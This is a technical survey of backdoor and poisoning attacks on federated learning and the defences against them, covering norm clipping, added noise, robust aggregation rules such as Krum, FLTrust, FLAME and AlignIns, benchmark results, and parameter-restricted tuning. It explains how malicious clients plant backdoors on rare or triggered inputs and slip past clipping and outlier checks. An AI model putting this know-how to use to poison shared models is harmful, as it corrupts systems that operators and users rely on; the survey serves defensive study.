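Common inputs therefore stayed protected until attackers made up a large share of the clients in each round. However, the evidence for green cars is limited because the test used only three photographs that the attacker hadn't trained on, with 200 variations of each.

Clipping also removed much of the benefit of writing updates directly. With clipping, data poisoning was at least 60% as successful as model poisoning on both tasks. This makes sense because an attacker who can't scale up an update can add little to the effect of ordinary training on bad data.

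### Attacks on tail inputs

A single client couldn't plant a tail backdoor in one round under the limit either. Without the limit it could, and the backdoor lasted much longer than a common one. On digits, the tail backdoor stayed in the model for at least 200 rounds, while honest training almost removed the common one within a few rounds.

An attacker who took part in every round did change the model's behaviour, even though the limit on parameter changes held throughout. The tail backdoor reached 50% success after 75 rounds on digits and 500 rounds on photographs. The median rule gave thresholds of 0.24–0.86 on digits and 1.96–2.81 on photographs. The derivation above shows that, at the highest of these thresholds, the attacker's total direct push was at most about 2.2 over 75 rounds on digits and 14 over 500 rounds on photographs.

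Lycklama and colleagues attribute this to the way models learn rare data. Real collections of text and images contain many kinds of example that appear only a few times, and a model has to memorise these to get them right, sometimes from a single client's data. It learns false labels for rare inputs the same way. If only one client has pictures of an airline's planes, nothing in the other clients' data shows whether that client's labels are true. A threshold tight enough to stop the model learning a false label would also stop it learning a true one.

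To test this explanation, they used images of pure random noise as the target, which are very unlike honest clients' data. The model memorised the attacker's labels almost perfectly in under 100 rounds. They also added an artificial mark to the common targets. This raised the attack's success by more than 85 points on digits and 25 on photographs, because no honest client had images with the mark. A backdoor with an artificial trigger can therefore behave like an attack on tail inputs, even if the underlying images are ordinary.

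Wang, Koyejo and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks*, explain why honest clients' updates don't remove a backdoor. Training changes a parameter in proportion to how much the change would reduce the client's errors. If a client has no examples of the targeted input, the backdoor causes no errors on its data, so its update hardly opposes the attacker's. An honest client with correctly labelled examples would produce an opposing update, because the backdoor would cause errors on them. Accordingly, the attacks in *Attack of the Tails* became weaker as honest clients held more of the targeted inputs, though they still worked fairly well when honest clients held half of them.

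### How often the attacker takes part

These results largely settle the early dispute. Clipping works well for the common inputs that Sun and colleagues tested, but it doesn't protect the rare inputs that Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues tested from an attacker who participates in many rounds. Lycklama and colleagues still recommend clipping because it stops the easiest attack, in which one client replaces the model in a single round. They argue that repeated attacks are unlikely in a large system because the attacker would need to control more than 1% of clients.

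This is plausible for phones. Matching one attacker among 30 clients would take about 217 attackers among the 6,500 phones in every round, or roughly 330,000 in a population of 10 million. That is 3.3%, far above the 0.01–0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical.

But an attacker with a smaller share might also succeed given more time. *Attack of the Tails* varied how often the attacker took part, from every round to once in 100 rounds. Less frequent attacks took longer but still planted the backdoor if training went on long enough. Three of the five tasks used 10 clients per round, so an attacker taking part once in 100 rounds would have an average weight of 0.1%, the same as 10,000 compromised phones in the phone example. The experiment varied only the frequency, so it doesn't show how much clipping would slow such an attack in a system of millions of phones.

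When the clients are organisations, most take part in every round, so the argument that attackers will seldom appear fails. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested clipping with 20 clients and an attacker who knew the threshold and all the honest updates. One malicious client defeated every threshold that still allowed useful training. With clipping, the backdoor worked on 90.5% of targeted inputs, compared with 99.6% without any defence, and accuracy on ordinary inputs was 87.9%.

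The single attacker here had a weight of 1/20, while the two attackers who had little success with green cars in *RoFL* had a combined weight of 2/100. That difference may help explain why this result looks much worse. Real attackers would also rarely see everyone else's updates before sending their own. The result is a worst case, but it does mean that a small group of organisations shouldn't rely on clipping alone against a determined member.

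### Choosing the threshold

A threshold should be close to the length of honest updates. In experiments by Lycklama and colleagues, a threshold of 10 on digits or 30 on photographs was so loose that an attacker who took part in every round could plant even a common backdoor. A threshold of 0.1 on digits or 1 on photographs was too tight, because honest clients had to shrink their updates so much that training slowed down. A threshold of 1 on digits or 5 on photographs stopped the common backdoor with hardly any loss of accuracy.

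Backdoor attacks can succeed under a tighter limit than attacks on overall accuracy. In the same experiments, backdoor attacks had significant success when the limit was 15 times the median update length, whereas attacks on overall accuracy began to work at around 30 times. An operator who tunes the limit by watching for drops in accuracy could therefore set it too high to stop backdoors.

No single clipping threshold suits every system. *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues, 2019) compared fixed thresholds on six tasks, testing values from 0.22 to 0.95 for one handwriting task and from 16 to 135 for one that used Stack Overflow posts. The right threshold also changes during training. *FLAME* (2021), a defence that includes clipping, adapts its threshold because updates become shorter as training proceeds. A fixed threshold that suits the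 first rounds may later allow attackers' updates to be larger relative to honest ones.

Basing the threshold on the median update length solves much of this problem. If four updates have length 1 and an attacker sends one of length 100, the mean is 20.8 but the median is still 1. Lycklama and colleagues multiplied the median by 1.5 because they expected that using the median alone would slow training drastically. With the multiplier, the threshold stopped the common backdoors without slowing training. The multiplier still needs tuning, but it depends less on the type of model than a fixed threshold does.

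The concern about clipping at the median itself may be exaggerated. Andrew and colleagues found that median clipping worked as well as the best fixed threshold on five of their six tasks. It shortens half the updates but keeps their directions, so much of their information still reaches the model.

Their method doesn't require clients to reveal the lengths of their updates. Each client reports only whether its update was within the current threshold $C$. If $b$ is the share that were, the server sets

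$$C \leftarrow C \cdot \exp(-0.2\,(b - 0.5))$$

If every update is too long, $b$ is 0 and the threshold rises by about 10.5% each round, so a threshold that starts far too low grows tenfold in about 25 rounds. The threshold stops changing when half the updates fit. False reports from a few clients have little effect. If 1% of clients always reported that their updates were too long, the threshold would settle where about 50.5% of honest updates fit instead of 50%.

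Google had mixed results with adaptive clipping. Xu and colleagues used it to estimate a threshold for a British English model, then fixed the threshold at 5. Fixed thresholds gave similar or slightly better models than adaptive clipping, which made no progress in the first 1,000 rounds of training a German model. Part of the difficulty was that their privacy method assumes a constant threshold, so it had to restart whenever the threshold changed.

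A threshold based on the lengths of honest updates can still be too loose when those updates are long. *FTA* (2023) tested a threshold that used the average length after removing the longest and shortest updates. It worked against earlier backdoor attacks on three image datasets but failed on a dataset of handwriting from many different people. In round 10, honest updates had a length of about 1.2 on the handwriting dataset, compared with 0.3 on one of the others, so malicious updates of a similar length passed unchanged. Differences between people's handwriting probably contribute to the longer updates, because clients with unusual data tend to need larger changes to a shared model.

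Recent work continues to adjust the threshold automatically:

- *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) uses the median length from one round as the threshold for the next.
- *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) cuts any update longer than the median down to the shortest length in the round. This weakens attackers more, but nearly half the updates in an entirely honest round are longer than the median, so many honest clients would lose influence too.
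- Wei, Jammine and Nait-Abdesselam (2026), in *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism*, have each client choose a separate threshold for every layer of the network, based on its own data. They designed this for privacy. It doesn't restrict a malicious client, which could choose any thresholds it liked.

### What added noise contributes

Many systems add random noise to the clipped average. In differential privacy, the noise hides any one person's contribution, and enough of it gives a mathematical guarantee. Sun and colleagues tried a much smaller amount, purely as a defence. With a clipping threshold of 5, which didn't stop the backdoor by itself, the noise made the attack noticeably less successful and hardly affected ordinary accuracy. They give the amount as 0.025 per parameter, but describe it as a variance in the text and a standard deviation in the figure. If it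 is a variance, the standard deviation was about 0.16, roughly six times as large.

Random noise doesn't cancel the effect of attackers who push the model in the same direction every round. Their total push grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Independent noise partly cancels itself, so its total in that direction grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. After 100 rounds, the total push is 100 times as large as after one round, while the total noise is only 10 times as large.

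The benefit more likely arises because noise slightly damages everything the model has learned, and honest clients then repair what their own data covers. They can restore common behaviour in every round, but a backdoor recovers only when the attacker returns. Honest behaviour on rare inputs would likewise recover only when clients that have such inputs return, and *Attack of the Tails* contains evidence of this. Noise suppressed the Southwest backdoor but also reduced overall accuracy. As the noise increased, accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes fell further than accuracy on planes in general. Adding noise to protect rare inputs may therefore make the model less accurate on them.

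The loss of accuracy also varies between tasks. Panda and colleagues found that, without any attackers, clipping reduced accuracy from 90% to 88%, while differential-privacy noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 reduced it to 70.5%. Noise that does little harm to a digit classifier can make another model much less accurate, so operators have to test the amount on their own task.

Noise can also interfere with other defences. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that the noise clients add for privacy weakens backdoors but makes malicious updates harder to distinguish from honest ones, so defences that look for unusual updates can miss them.

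## Combining updates so that a minority cannot steer the model

Clipping limits how much a malicious update can add to the average, but the average still includes every update. An aggregation rule can instead compare the updates from one round and give little or no weight to those that differ from the rest. Most of these rules work only if a majority of the clients in the round are honest.

### One malicious number out of five

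Suppose five clients each propose a change to a single parameter. Four are honest and send 1, 2, 3 and 6, which average 3. The fifth is malicious. The server could combine the five numbers by taking their mean, their median (the middle number after sorting), or their trimmed mean, which drops a fixed number of values from each end, here one, and averages the rest.

| Rule | Attacker sends 100 | Attacker sends 1,000 | Attacker sends −100 |
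|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22.4 | 202.4 | −17.6 |
| Median | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.67 | 3.67 | 2 |

The attacker can move the mean anywhere. Whatever the attacker sends, the median stays between 2 and 3 and the trimmed mean stays between 2 and 3.67.

The trimmed mean needs to drop at least as many values from each end as there are attackers. If a second attacker replaced the 6 with another 100, dropping one value from each end would leave 2, 3 and 100, which average 35. The median would still be 3, but a third attacker could control it.

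Both rules also depend on the honest clients sending numbers that are close together. If the honest clients had sent 1, 2, 30 and 60, a single attacker could have put the median anywhere between 2 and 30.

### From single numbers to whole updates

There are several ways to extend these ideas to a real update, which contains many parameters, often millions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe and test the main methods in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2025).

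The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each parameter separately, and the trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately. Both methods can therefore discard what honest clients have learned. If three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), their average is (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), but the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0).

Blanchard and colleagues, who proved that one sender can control a plain average, proposed a rule called Krum that selects a whole update. With $n$ updates, of which up to $f$ may be malicious, the server:

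1. calculates the squared distance between every pair of updates
2. gives each update a score, which is the sum of its $n-f-2$ smallest squared distances
3. uses the update with the lowest score and ignores all the others

For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 6 and 100, with $f=1$, each score is the sum of two squared distances. The scores are 5, 2, 5, 25 and 18,245, so Krum returns 2. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. When it uses three, it averages 1, 2 and 3, which excludes both the attacker's 100 and the 6 sent by an honest client.

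Krum can also accept an update with a large change to a single parameter, because it measures distance across all the parameters together. Suppose honest updates have ten million parameters and any two typically differ by 0.001 in each, which puts them about 3.2 apart. A malicious update close to the honest average everywhere else could be off by about 2 in one parameter without being farther from the honest updates than they are from each other. The coordinate-wise median would block this change.

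The geometric median is the point $v$ with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

$$\arg\min_v \sum_{i=1}^{n}\|v-\Delta_i\|$$

For single numbers, the geometric median is the ordinary median. The plain average minimises the sum of squared distances instead, so an update pulls harder on it the farther away it is. Every update pulls on the geometric median with the same strength, so an attacker gains little by sending an enormous one. The server finds the geometric median by repeatedly taking a weighted average that gives distant updates less weight. For the three honest clients above, the geometric median is (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), the same as the average.

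### Comparing updates with a trusted one

FLTrust, which Xiaoyu Cao and others proposed in 2020, doesn't need an honest majority. The server holds a small, clean dataset and trains on it in every round to produce its own update, $\Delta_0$. It then calculates the cosine of the angle between $\Delta_0$ and each client's update. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. FLTrust uses the cosine as a trust score $s_i$, replacing negative values with zero. It rescales every update to the length of $\Delta_0$ and takes an average weighted by trust:

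$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i}\sum_i s_i\,\frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_i\|}\,\Delta_i$$

In the toy keyboard, suppose the server's own update is (0.2, 0.0). Client A's update (0.2, −0.1) gets a trust score of 0.89 and B's update (0.1, 0.1) gets 0.71. The attacker's invented update (−6.3, 7.5) has a cosine of −0.64 with the server's update, so its score is zero. The combined update is (0.16, 0.01), and the new model is (1.16, 0.51), close to the (1.2, 0.5) that three honest clients produced.

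With FLTrust, the combined update can never be longer than the server's own, even if every client is malicious. But FLTrust gives some weight to any update less than 90 degrees from the server's, so a backdoor can get through if the rest of the malicious update resembles ordinary training. Honest clients lose their influence if their data is so different from the server's that their updates are 90 degrees or more from the server's update.

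### Clusters, clipping and noise

*FLAME* combines three defences and needs no trusted data, but it assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. In each round, the server:

1. measures the angle between every pair of clients' models
2. looks for a cluster of models with similar directions that contains more than half the clients, and rejects all the others
3. finds the median length of all the updates, including the rejected ones, and clips the accepted updates to it
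4. averages the clipped updates and adds random noise

Many earlier defences sorted clients into a fixed number of groups. An attacker could defeat them by planting several backdoors at once, so that at least one set of malicious clients was grouped with the honest ones. FLAME avoids this by treating every update outside the majority cluster as an outlier.

The noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of $\lambda$ times the clipping threshold, where

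$$\lambda=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

This formula comes from differential privacy, where smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give a stronger guarantee. *FLAME* argues that this much noise eliminates backdoors, but its formal argument covers only linear models, and for deep networks it relies on experiments. The formula also requires an impractical amount of noise at strong privacy settings. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, $\lambda$ is about 4.8, so in a network with a million parameters the noise would be about 4,800 times as long as the longest clipped update. A usable model needs a far larger $\varepsilon$, which gives a far weaker guarantee.

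### What a robust rule guarantees

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (2024), use a definition that covers many of these rules. An aggregation rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any updates $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and any group $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar{x}_S\|^2$$

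Here $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of the updates in $S$. The left side is the squared distance between the rule's result and that average. The right side is $\kappa$ times the group's spread, which is the average squared distance of its updates from $\bar{x}_S$. The inequality must hold for every possible group because the server cannot identify which clients are honest.

In the example with five numbers, the honest values 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a spread of 3.5. An attacker who sends −100 moves the median to 2, which is 1 away from the honest average, and the square of that distance is 0.29 times the spread. The mean ends up 20.6 away, and the square of that distance is 121 times the spread. The attacker could make this ratio arbitrarily large by sending a more extreme value, so the mean isn't robust for any $\kappa$.

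The coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean, geometric median and Multi-Krum all meet the definition. No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. With 20 clients, this minimum is 0.06 for one attacker, 0.33 for four and 4.5 for nine.

### Why different data weakens the guarantee

Differences between honest clients' data, called heterogeneity, increase the spread of their updates. If the honest updates were ten times as far apart, attackers could move the result ten times as far with the same $\kappa$.

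It also leads robust rules to ignore honest clients. Suppose eight of ten clients send 0, two send 1, and the rule must tolerate two attackers. If the two clients that sent 1 are malicious, the honest updates are all 0 and have no spread, so the definition requires a result of exactly 0. But if those two are honest clients with rare data, and two of the clients that sent 0 are malicious, the honest average is 0.25. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it must return 0 in both, and the clients with rare data have no influence.

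This happens with every $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule. Clipping had the same problem with tail inputs. In practice, honest updates are rarely identical, so less is usually lost than in this example.

The problem also limits the final model. Training tries to reduce the honest clients' average error, and the gradient of that error is zero when no small change to the parameters would help. Allouah and colleagues give a lower limit on the squared length of the gradient that any training method can guarantee to reach in the worst case:

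$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2$$

$G$ measures how much honest clients' gradients still disagree when their average is zero, and $B$ measures how much the disagreement grows as the average gradient gets longer. With four attackers among 20 clients and $B=0$, the limit is $0.083\,G^2$, so doubling $G$ quadruples it. A larger $B$ also lowers the share of attackers a system can tolerate. No method can give a guarantee once half the clients are malicious if $B=0$, or once a third are malicious if $B=1$.

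### Clipping before a robust rule

Allouah and colleagues proved that a robust rule loses its guarantee if the updates are first clipped at a fixed threshold.

Suppose the threshold is $C$ and all the honest updates are identical, with length $2C$. Their spread is zero, so a robust combination would have to return exactly that update. But clipping first halves every honest update. The clipped updates are still identical, so the rule returns the halved version. The error is $C$, while the definition allows an error of $\kappa$ times zero, which is zero for every $\kappa$.

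In this example, clipping only slows down training. When clients' data differ, it can also change the direction of the average. The average of two honest updates, (4, 0) and (0, 1), is (2, 0.5), but after clipping to length 1 it is (0.5, 0.5). In an experiment on handwritten digits with 10 honest clients, three attackers and extremely heterogeneous data, clipping to a fixed threshold of 2 worked against attackers who reversed their updates but failed against attackers who changed the labels in their training data.

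Adaptive robust clipping sets the threshold from the updates themselves. The server sorts them by length and calculates

$$k=\left\lfloor \frac{2f(n-f)}{n}\right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. It clips the $k$ longest updates to the length of the next longest. With 20 clients and up to four attackers, $k$ is 6, so the threshold is the length of the seventh-longest update. If the 16 honest updates are identical, the seventh-longest has the honest length whatever the attackers send, and clipping leaves the honest updates unchanged.

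With this threshold, an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule remains robust, with a constant of at most $\kappa+2f/(n-2f)$, which is never more than $3\kappa$. The proof relies on enough of the honest updates always staying unclipped. The combined update also can't be longer than the longest honest one, which the original rules don't ensure.

The guarantee is up to three times looser, but the results were much better. Allouah and colleagues trained a classifier of small photographs with 16 honest clients and one attacker. They tried five attacks, noted the highest accuracy that the model reached during each, and reported the lowest of the five figures:

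| Rule | Different data, no clipping | Different data, adaptive clipping | Very different data, no clipping | Very different data, adaptive clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6% | 67.8% | 40.7% | 60.5% |
| Geometric median | 41.2% | 67.0% | 16.0% | 60.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 43.4% | 69.4% | 13.7% | 62.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 50.9% | 68.7% | 40.5% | 59.9% |

Plain averaging without an attacker reached 76.5% and 70%. One attacker among 17 clients was therefore enough to defeat some rules that are optimal in theory, even though the server first mixed each update with its nearest neighbours to reduce the effect of heterogeneity.

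Allouah and colleagues attribute the gap to the starting model. The lower limit above allows for any starting model, however bad. With a sensible one, honest updates have moderate length, and adaptive clipping limits attackers' updates to that length. When they made the starting parameters worse, clipping's advantage shrank and eventually disappeared. Clipping also made little difference when clients had similar data and there were few attackers. The experiments measured damage to overall accuracy, so they don't establish that adaptive clipping stops backdoors.

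### The FLPoison benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called FLPoison to compare defences under the same conditions. It covers 2,040 settings, which combine 15 attacks, 17 defences, two image datasets, two training algorithms and two levels of heterogeneity. Eight of the attacks use model poisoning to reduce accuracy. The other seven are meant to cause particular errors, mostly through backdoors. All seven corrupt training data, and five also tamper with the training or the update.

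The attackers were very strong. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard dataset, they controlled 24 of 50 clients, or 48%, and every client took part in every round. Some of the runs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, apparently had four attackers among 20 clients. The averages for the main rules were:

| Rule | Attack success, digits | Attack success, photographs | Accuracy under model poisoning, digits | Accuracy under model poisoning, photographs |
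|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 76.7% | 57.9% | 62.4% | 57.2% |
| Norm clipping | 75.6% | 54.5% | 77.9% | 65.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 69.2% | 62.2% | 59.1% | 61.8% |
| Geometric median | 62.5% | 51.7% | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 42.4% | 54.5% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 32.5% | 8.6% | 57.2% | 64.6% |
| Krum | 29.1% | 9.0% | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| FLAME | 22.2% | 17.9% | 76.6% | 67.4% |
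| FLTrust | 18.8% | 46.3% | 92.0% | 72.0% |

The attack success rates cover the seven attacks that cause particular errors, and a lower rate is better.

Clipping hardly reduced attack success on digits, although in earlier studies it stopped backdoors on common inputs. The number of attackers explains much of the difference. With a threshold of $C$, 24 attackers among 50 clients can directly move the model by $0.48C$ each round. One attacker among 30, as in the digit experiments by Lycklama and colleagues, can move it by only $0.033C$. Clipping also failed in their experiments once there were many attackers, so the two sets of results are consistent. In FLPoison, clipping still raised accuracy on digits by more than 15 points under model poisoning.

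The trimmed mean has a similar problem with so many attackers. To be sure of excluding 24 extreme values, it would have to drop 24 from each end and average the remaining two.

No rule was best at everything. FLTrust had the lowest attack success on digits, but Multi-Krum did much better on photographs, though it did worse than the plain average against model poisoning on digits. FLAME was reasonably good throughout. FLTrust had an advantage because its trusted data had the same distribution as the clients' data, which an operator may not be able to arrange.

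Results differ between datasets, which is a reason to distrust any defence tested on only one. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) found that around 30% of the defence papers it reviewed used only MNIST, which it calls intrinsically robust, and 40% used simplistic attacks. In FLPoison, however, attacks under plain averaging succeeded more often on MNIST than on the photographs, so MNIST isn't always the easier dataset to defend.

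Heterogeneity had the effect that the theory predicts. These are the results on digits when clients did a single step of local training per round:

| Rule | Accuracy under model poisoning, similar data | Accuracy under model poisoning, different data | Attack success, similar data | Attack success, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.2% | 47.0% | 77.7% | 62.5% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 21.1% | 39.3% |
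| Multi-Krum | 70.3% | 46.0% | 11.8% | 44.4% |
| FLAME | 94.4% | 55.0% | 11.8% | 30.3% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% | 20.1% | 20.4% |

The median and FLAME worked very well when clients had similar data, but lost most of their advantage in accuracy when the data differed. FLTrust lost much less, probably because it compares each client with the server's data rather than with other clients.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of attackers on digits, using the strongest attacks. Raising that share from 10% to 48% reduced accuracy under model poisoning by about 35% with Krum and 20% with FLAME, but only about 1% with FLTrust. FLAME did better than FLTrust against the three strongest backdoor attacks, although FLTrust had the lower average across all seven.

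### Looking more closely at direction

A malicious update can have an ordinary length but an unusual direction. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) presents AlignIns, a defence that checks direction in two ways.

The server first calculates the cosine of the angle between each update and the global model's current parameters. For each parameter, it then finds the majority sign, meaning whether most clients' updates would raise or lower that parameter. It takes the largest 30% of the entries in each update and calculates what share match the majority signs. It leaves out smaller entries because they are often close to random and would hide the differences between updates.

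AlignIns rejects an update if either measure is more than one standard deviation from the median. It then clips the remaining updates to their median length and averages them. If both measures followed a bell curve and were independent, this strict cut-off would reject about 53% of updates in a round with no attackers. Even so, when clients had similar data and there was no attack, accuracy on small photographs was 88.6%, compared with 89.5% for plain averaging. When clients have similar data, the accepted updates can stand in for the rejected ones, but they can't replace updates from a client with rare data.

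Xu, Zhang and Hu tested AlignIns with 20 clients, four of them malicious. Across three backdoor attacks on small photographs, with similar data, the average success rate was 2.2%, compared with 61.7% for plain averaging. They also tested the parts separately against one of the attacks:

| Defence | Attack success, similar data | Attack success, different data |
|---|---|---|
| Sign check | 2.9% | 94.1% |
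| Angle check | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Both checks | 2.0% | 47.0% |
| Both checks and clipping | 2.4% | 1.7% |

Either check was enough when clients had similar data, but when their data differed, both checks together still missed much of the attack, and clipping was decisive. AlignIns also did well when the server selected 20 of 100 clients per round. In that setting, with different data across clients, the attack succeeded on 1.9% of inputs and ordinary accuracy was 79.5%.

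Its theoretical guarantee requires fewer than a third of the clients to be malicious and adds little to what clipping provides. The guarantee limits the squared distance between the combined update and the honest average to a quantity that includes $8c^2$, even without attackers, where $c$ is the clipping threshold. Clipping alone keeps the combined update within length $c$, so if the honest average also has length at most $c$, the squared distance between them is at most $4c^2$, which is already smaller.

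The main comparison doesn't include FLAME or FLTrust, so it doesn't show whether AlignIns is better than either. Comparing results from different papers can't show this either. On the same photographs, attacks against Multi-Krum succeeded 56.6% of the time in this study but 8.6% in FLPoison, which used different networks, attacks and training schedules. *BackFed* was designed to reduce this kind of inconsistency.

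### Which rule suits which system

Clipping followed by a plain average has two advantages for phones. People's data differs a great deal, so if attackers are as rare as Shejwalkar and colleagues expect, a rule that rejects unusual clients would mostly reject honest ones. Krum and FLAME would also need a lot of computation to compare every pair of updates, since 6,500 phones make about 21 million pairs. Clipping needs only the length of each update, so the server doesn't have to compare clients.

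A small group of organisations has more reason to use a robust rule, because each member has much more influence, but its size limits which rules it can use. Krum requires $n$ to be greater than $2f+2$, so it needs at least five clients to tolerate one attacker, and the three US nuclear-security laboratories couldn't use it. They could use the coordinate-wise median, which would keep each parameter's change between the values from the two honest laboratories, though that range might be wide if their data differed.

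If the organisations have similar data, such as scans from the same type of machine, FLAME and Multi-Krum are good candidates against backdoors. FLAME is the safer choice if the attacker might also try to wreck overall accuracy. The coordinate-wise median is simpler and needs no clustering or noise, but it was less effective against backdoors in FLPoison.

If the clients' data differs, FLTrust is the best-supported defence against attacks on accuracy, provided that the operator can collect a clean dataset that represents all the clients. Without such a dataset, adaptive clipping followed by a trimmed mean or median is a reasonable defence of overall accuracy. AlignIns has promising results against backdoors when about a fifth of the clients are malicious, but most of those results come from its own designers.

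Rare inputs remain difficult in all these systems. Trusted data helps only if it includes examples of them, and an operator who knows which rare inputs matter can collect those examples.

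## Restricting which parameters may change

Clipping and robust aggregation rules leave every parameter open to change. An operator can also freeze most of the model and let clients train only a small part of it. Engineers usually do this to save memory and bandwidth, and it doesn't reliably protect the model from attack. Published experiments show that an attacker who can change only a small fraction of the parameters, such as 0.1%, often still has considerable power over the model.

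### Three ways to train fewer parameters

Much of a neural network consists of linear layers. A linear layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a list of biases $b$:

$$y = Wx + b$$

If the input and output each contain 4,096 numbers, $W$ has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million, while $b$ has only 4,096.

Bias-only tuning trains the biases $b$ and freezes the weights $W$. In *BitFit*, Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) applied it to BERT, an early family of language models in which biases make up 0.08–0.09% of the parameters. They also trained a small final layer for each task.

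On a phone or a smaller device, the main benefit is lower memory use during training. To adjust $W$, the training program needs the layer's input $x$, so it has to keep the inputs of all the trainable layers in memory. But the adjustment to $b$ doesn't depend on $x$. Cai, Gan and colleagues (2020) used this in *TinyTL* to reduce training memory by up to 6.5 times with little loss of accuracy. On a set of car photographs, TinyTL matched full tuning with 4.6 times less memory, according to *Enable Deep Learning on Mobile Devices* (2022). TinyTL also adds small trainable modules to make up for the frozen weights, so it isn't purely bias-only.

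Sparse updates train a few selected weights, and often some biases, and freeze the rest. *On-Device Training Under 256KB Memory* (2022) describes a method for selecting them for microcontrollers, the tiny computers inside appliances and sensors. The method estimates how much each part of the network contributes to accuracy, then looks for the best combination that fits in memory. *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (2026), a survey, reports about 72% accuracy with 138 kB of extra memory for sparse updates, compared with 70% and 545 kB for training the last few layers. Bias-only tuning needs even less memory, but *Tiny Machine Learning* (2024) notes that its accuracy soon stops improving.

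A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $A$ has $r$ rows and 4,096 columns, and $B$ has 4,096 rows and $r$ columns. The number $r$ is the adapter's rank, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the adapter affects the layer. In federated training with adapters, as Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) explain in *When the Aggregator Cheats*, clients train $A$ and $B$, and the server averages only those matrices. This makes updates much smaller to send:

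| What a client trains in the layer | Trainable parameters | Compared with all weights | Size at 2 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 16,777,216 | 100% | 33.6 MB |
| A fixed 1% of the weights | 167,772 | 1% | 336 kB |
| Rank-8 adapter | 65,536 | 0.39% | 131 kB |
| Rank-1 adapter | 8,192 | 0.05% | 16 kB |
| Biases | 4,096 | 0.02% | 8 kB |

### What freezing guarantees

As long as the restriction holds, the frozen parameters don't change, so the operator can undo the training completely by restoring the old biases or discarding the adapter. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) notes that an operator can also merge $BA$ into $W$ after training so that the adapter doesn't slow the model down. The operator then needs a copy of the original weights or of the adapter to undo the training. Undoing the training also removes whatever honest clients taught the model, because the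 server has averaged their updates with the malicious ones.

Freezing some parameters doesn't limit how far the others can move. An adapter also changes far more weights than it has parameters. For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 parameters. If they all equal 1 and $\alpha$ is 1, then $BA$ adds 1 to each of the layer's 16.8 million weights.

Changing even a single parameter can greatly alter a model's behavior. Suppose the toy keyboard has a bias $b$, so that it replaces a word if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ is above zero, and clients can train only $b$. With the weights frozen at (1.2, 0.5), a bias of −1,000 would stop almost all corrections. But no bias could make the keyboard favor rare words over common ones, as the attacker did earlier, because the frozen weights still give a more common suggestion a higher sum when everything else is equal.

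The form of a restriction can also rule out some kinds of change in language models. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) trains one list of adjustments to the scores that a model gives each possible next word or word fragment, and these stay the same whatever text came before. The adjustments changed the layout of answers and when the model stopped writing, but they couldn't adapt its reasoning to the context. Biases deeper inside a network are less limited because later layers combine them with information about the input.

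### How much a few parameters can change

Bias-only tuning can teach a model about as much as full tuning. On a standard set of language tests, Ben-Zaken and colleagues measured these average scores for the smaller of two BERT models:

| What they trained | Share of parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 82.3 |
| All biases | 0.09% | 82.4 |
| About half the biases | 0.04% | 81.1 |
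| Randomly chosen parameters | 0.09% | 78.5 |
| None of BERT's parameters | 0% | 62.1 |

Even tuning a random choice of parameters achieved about four-fifths of the improvement from full tuning. But full tuning did better when there was more training data, so tuning only a small set of parameters limits how much a model can learn.

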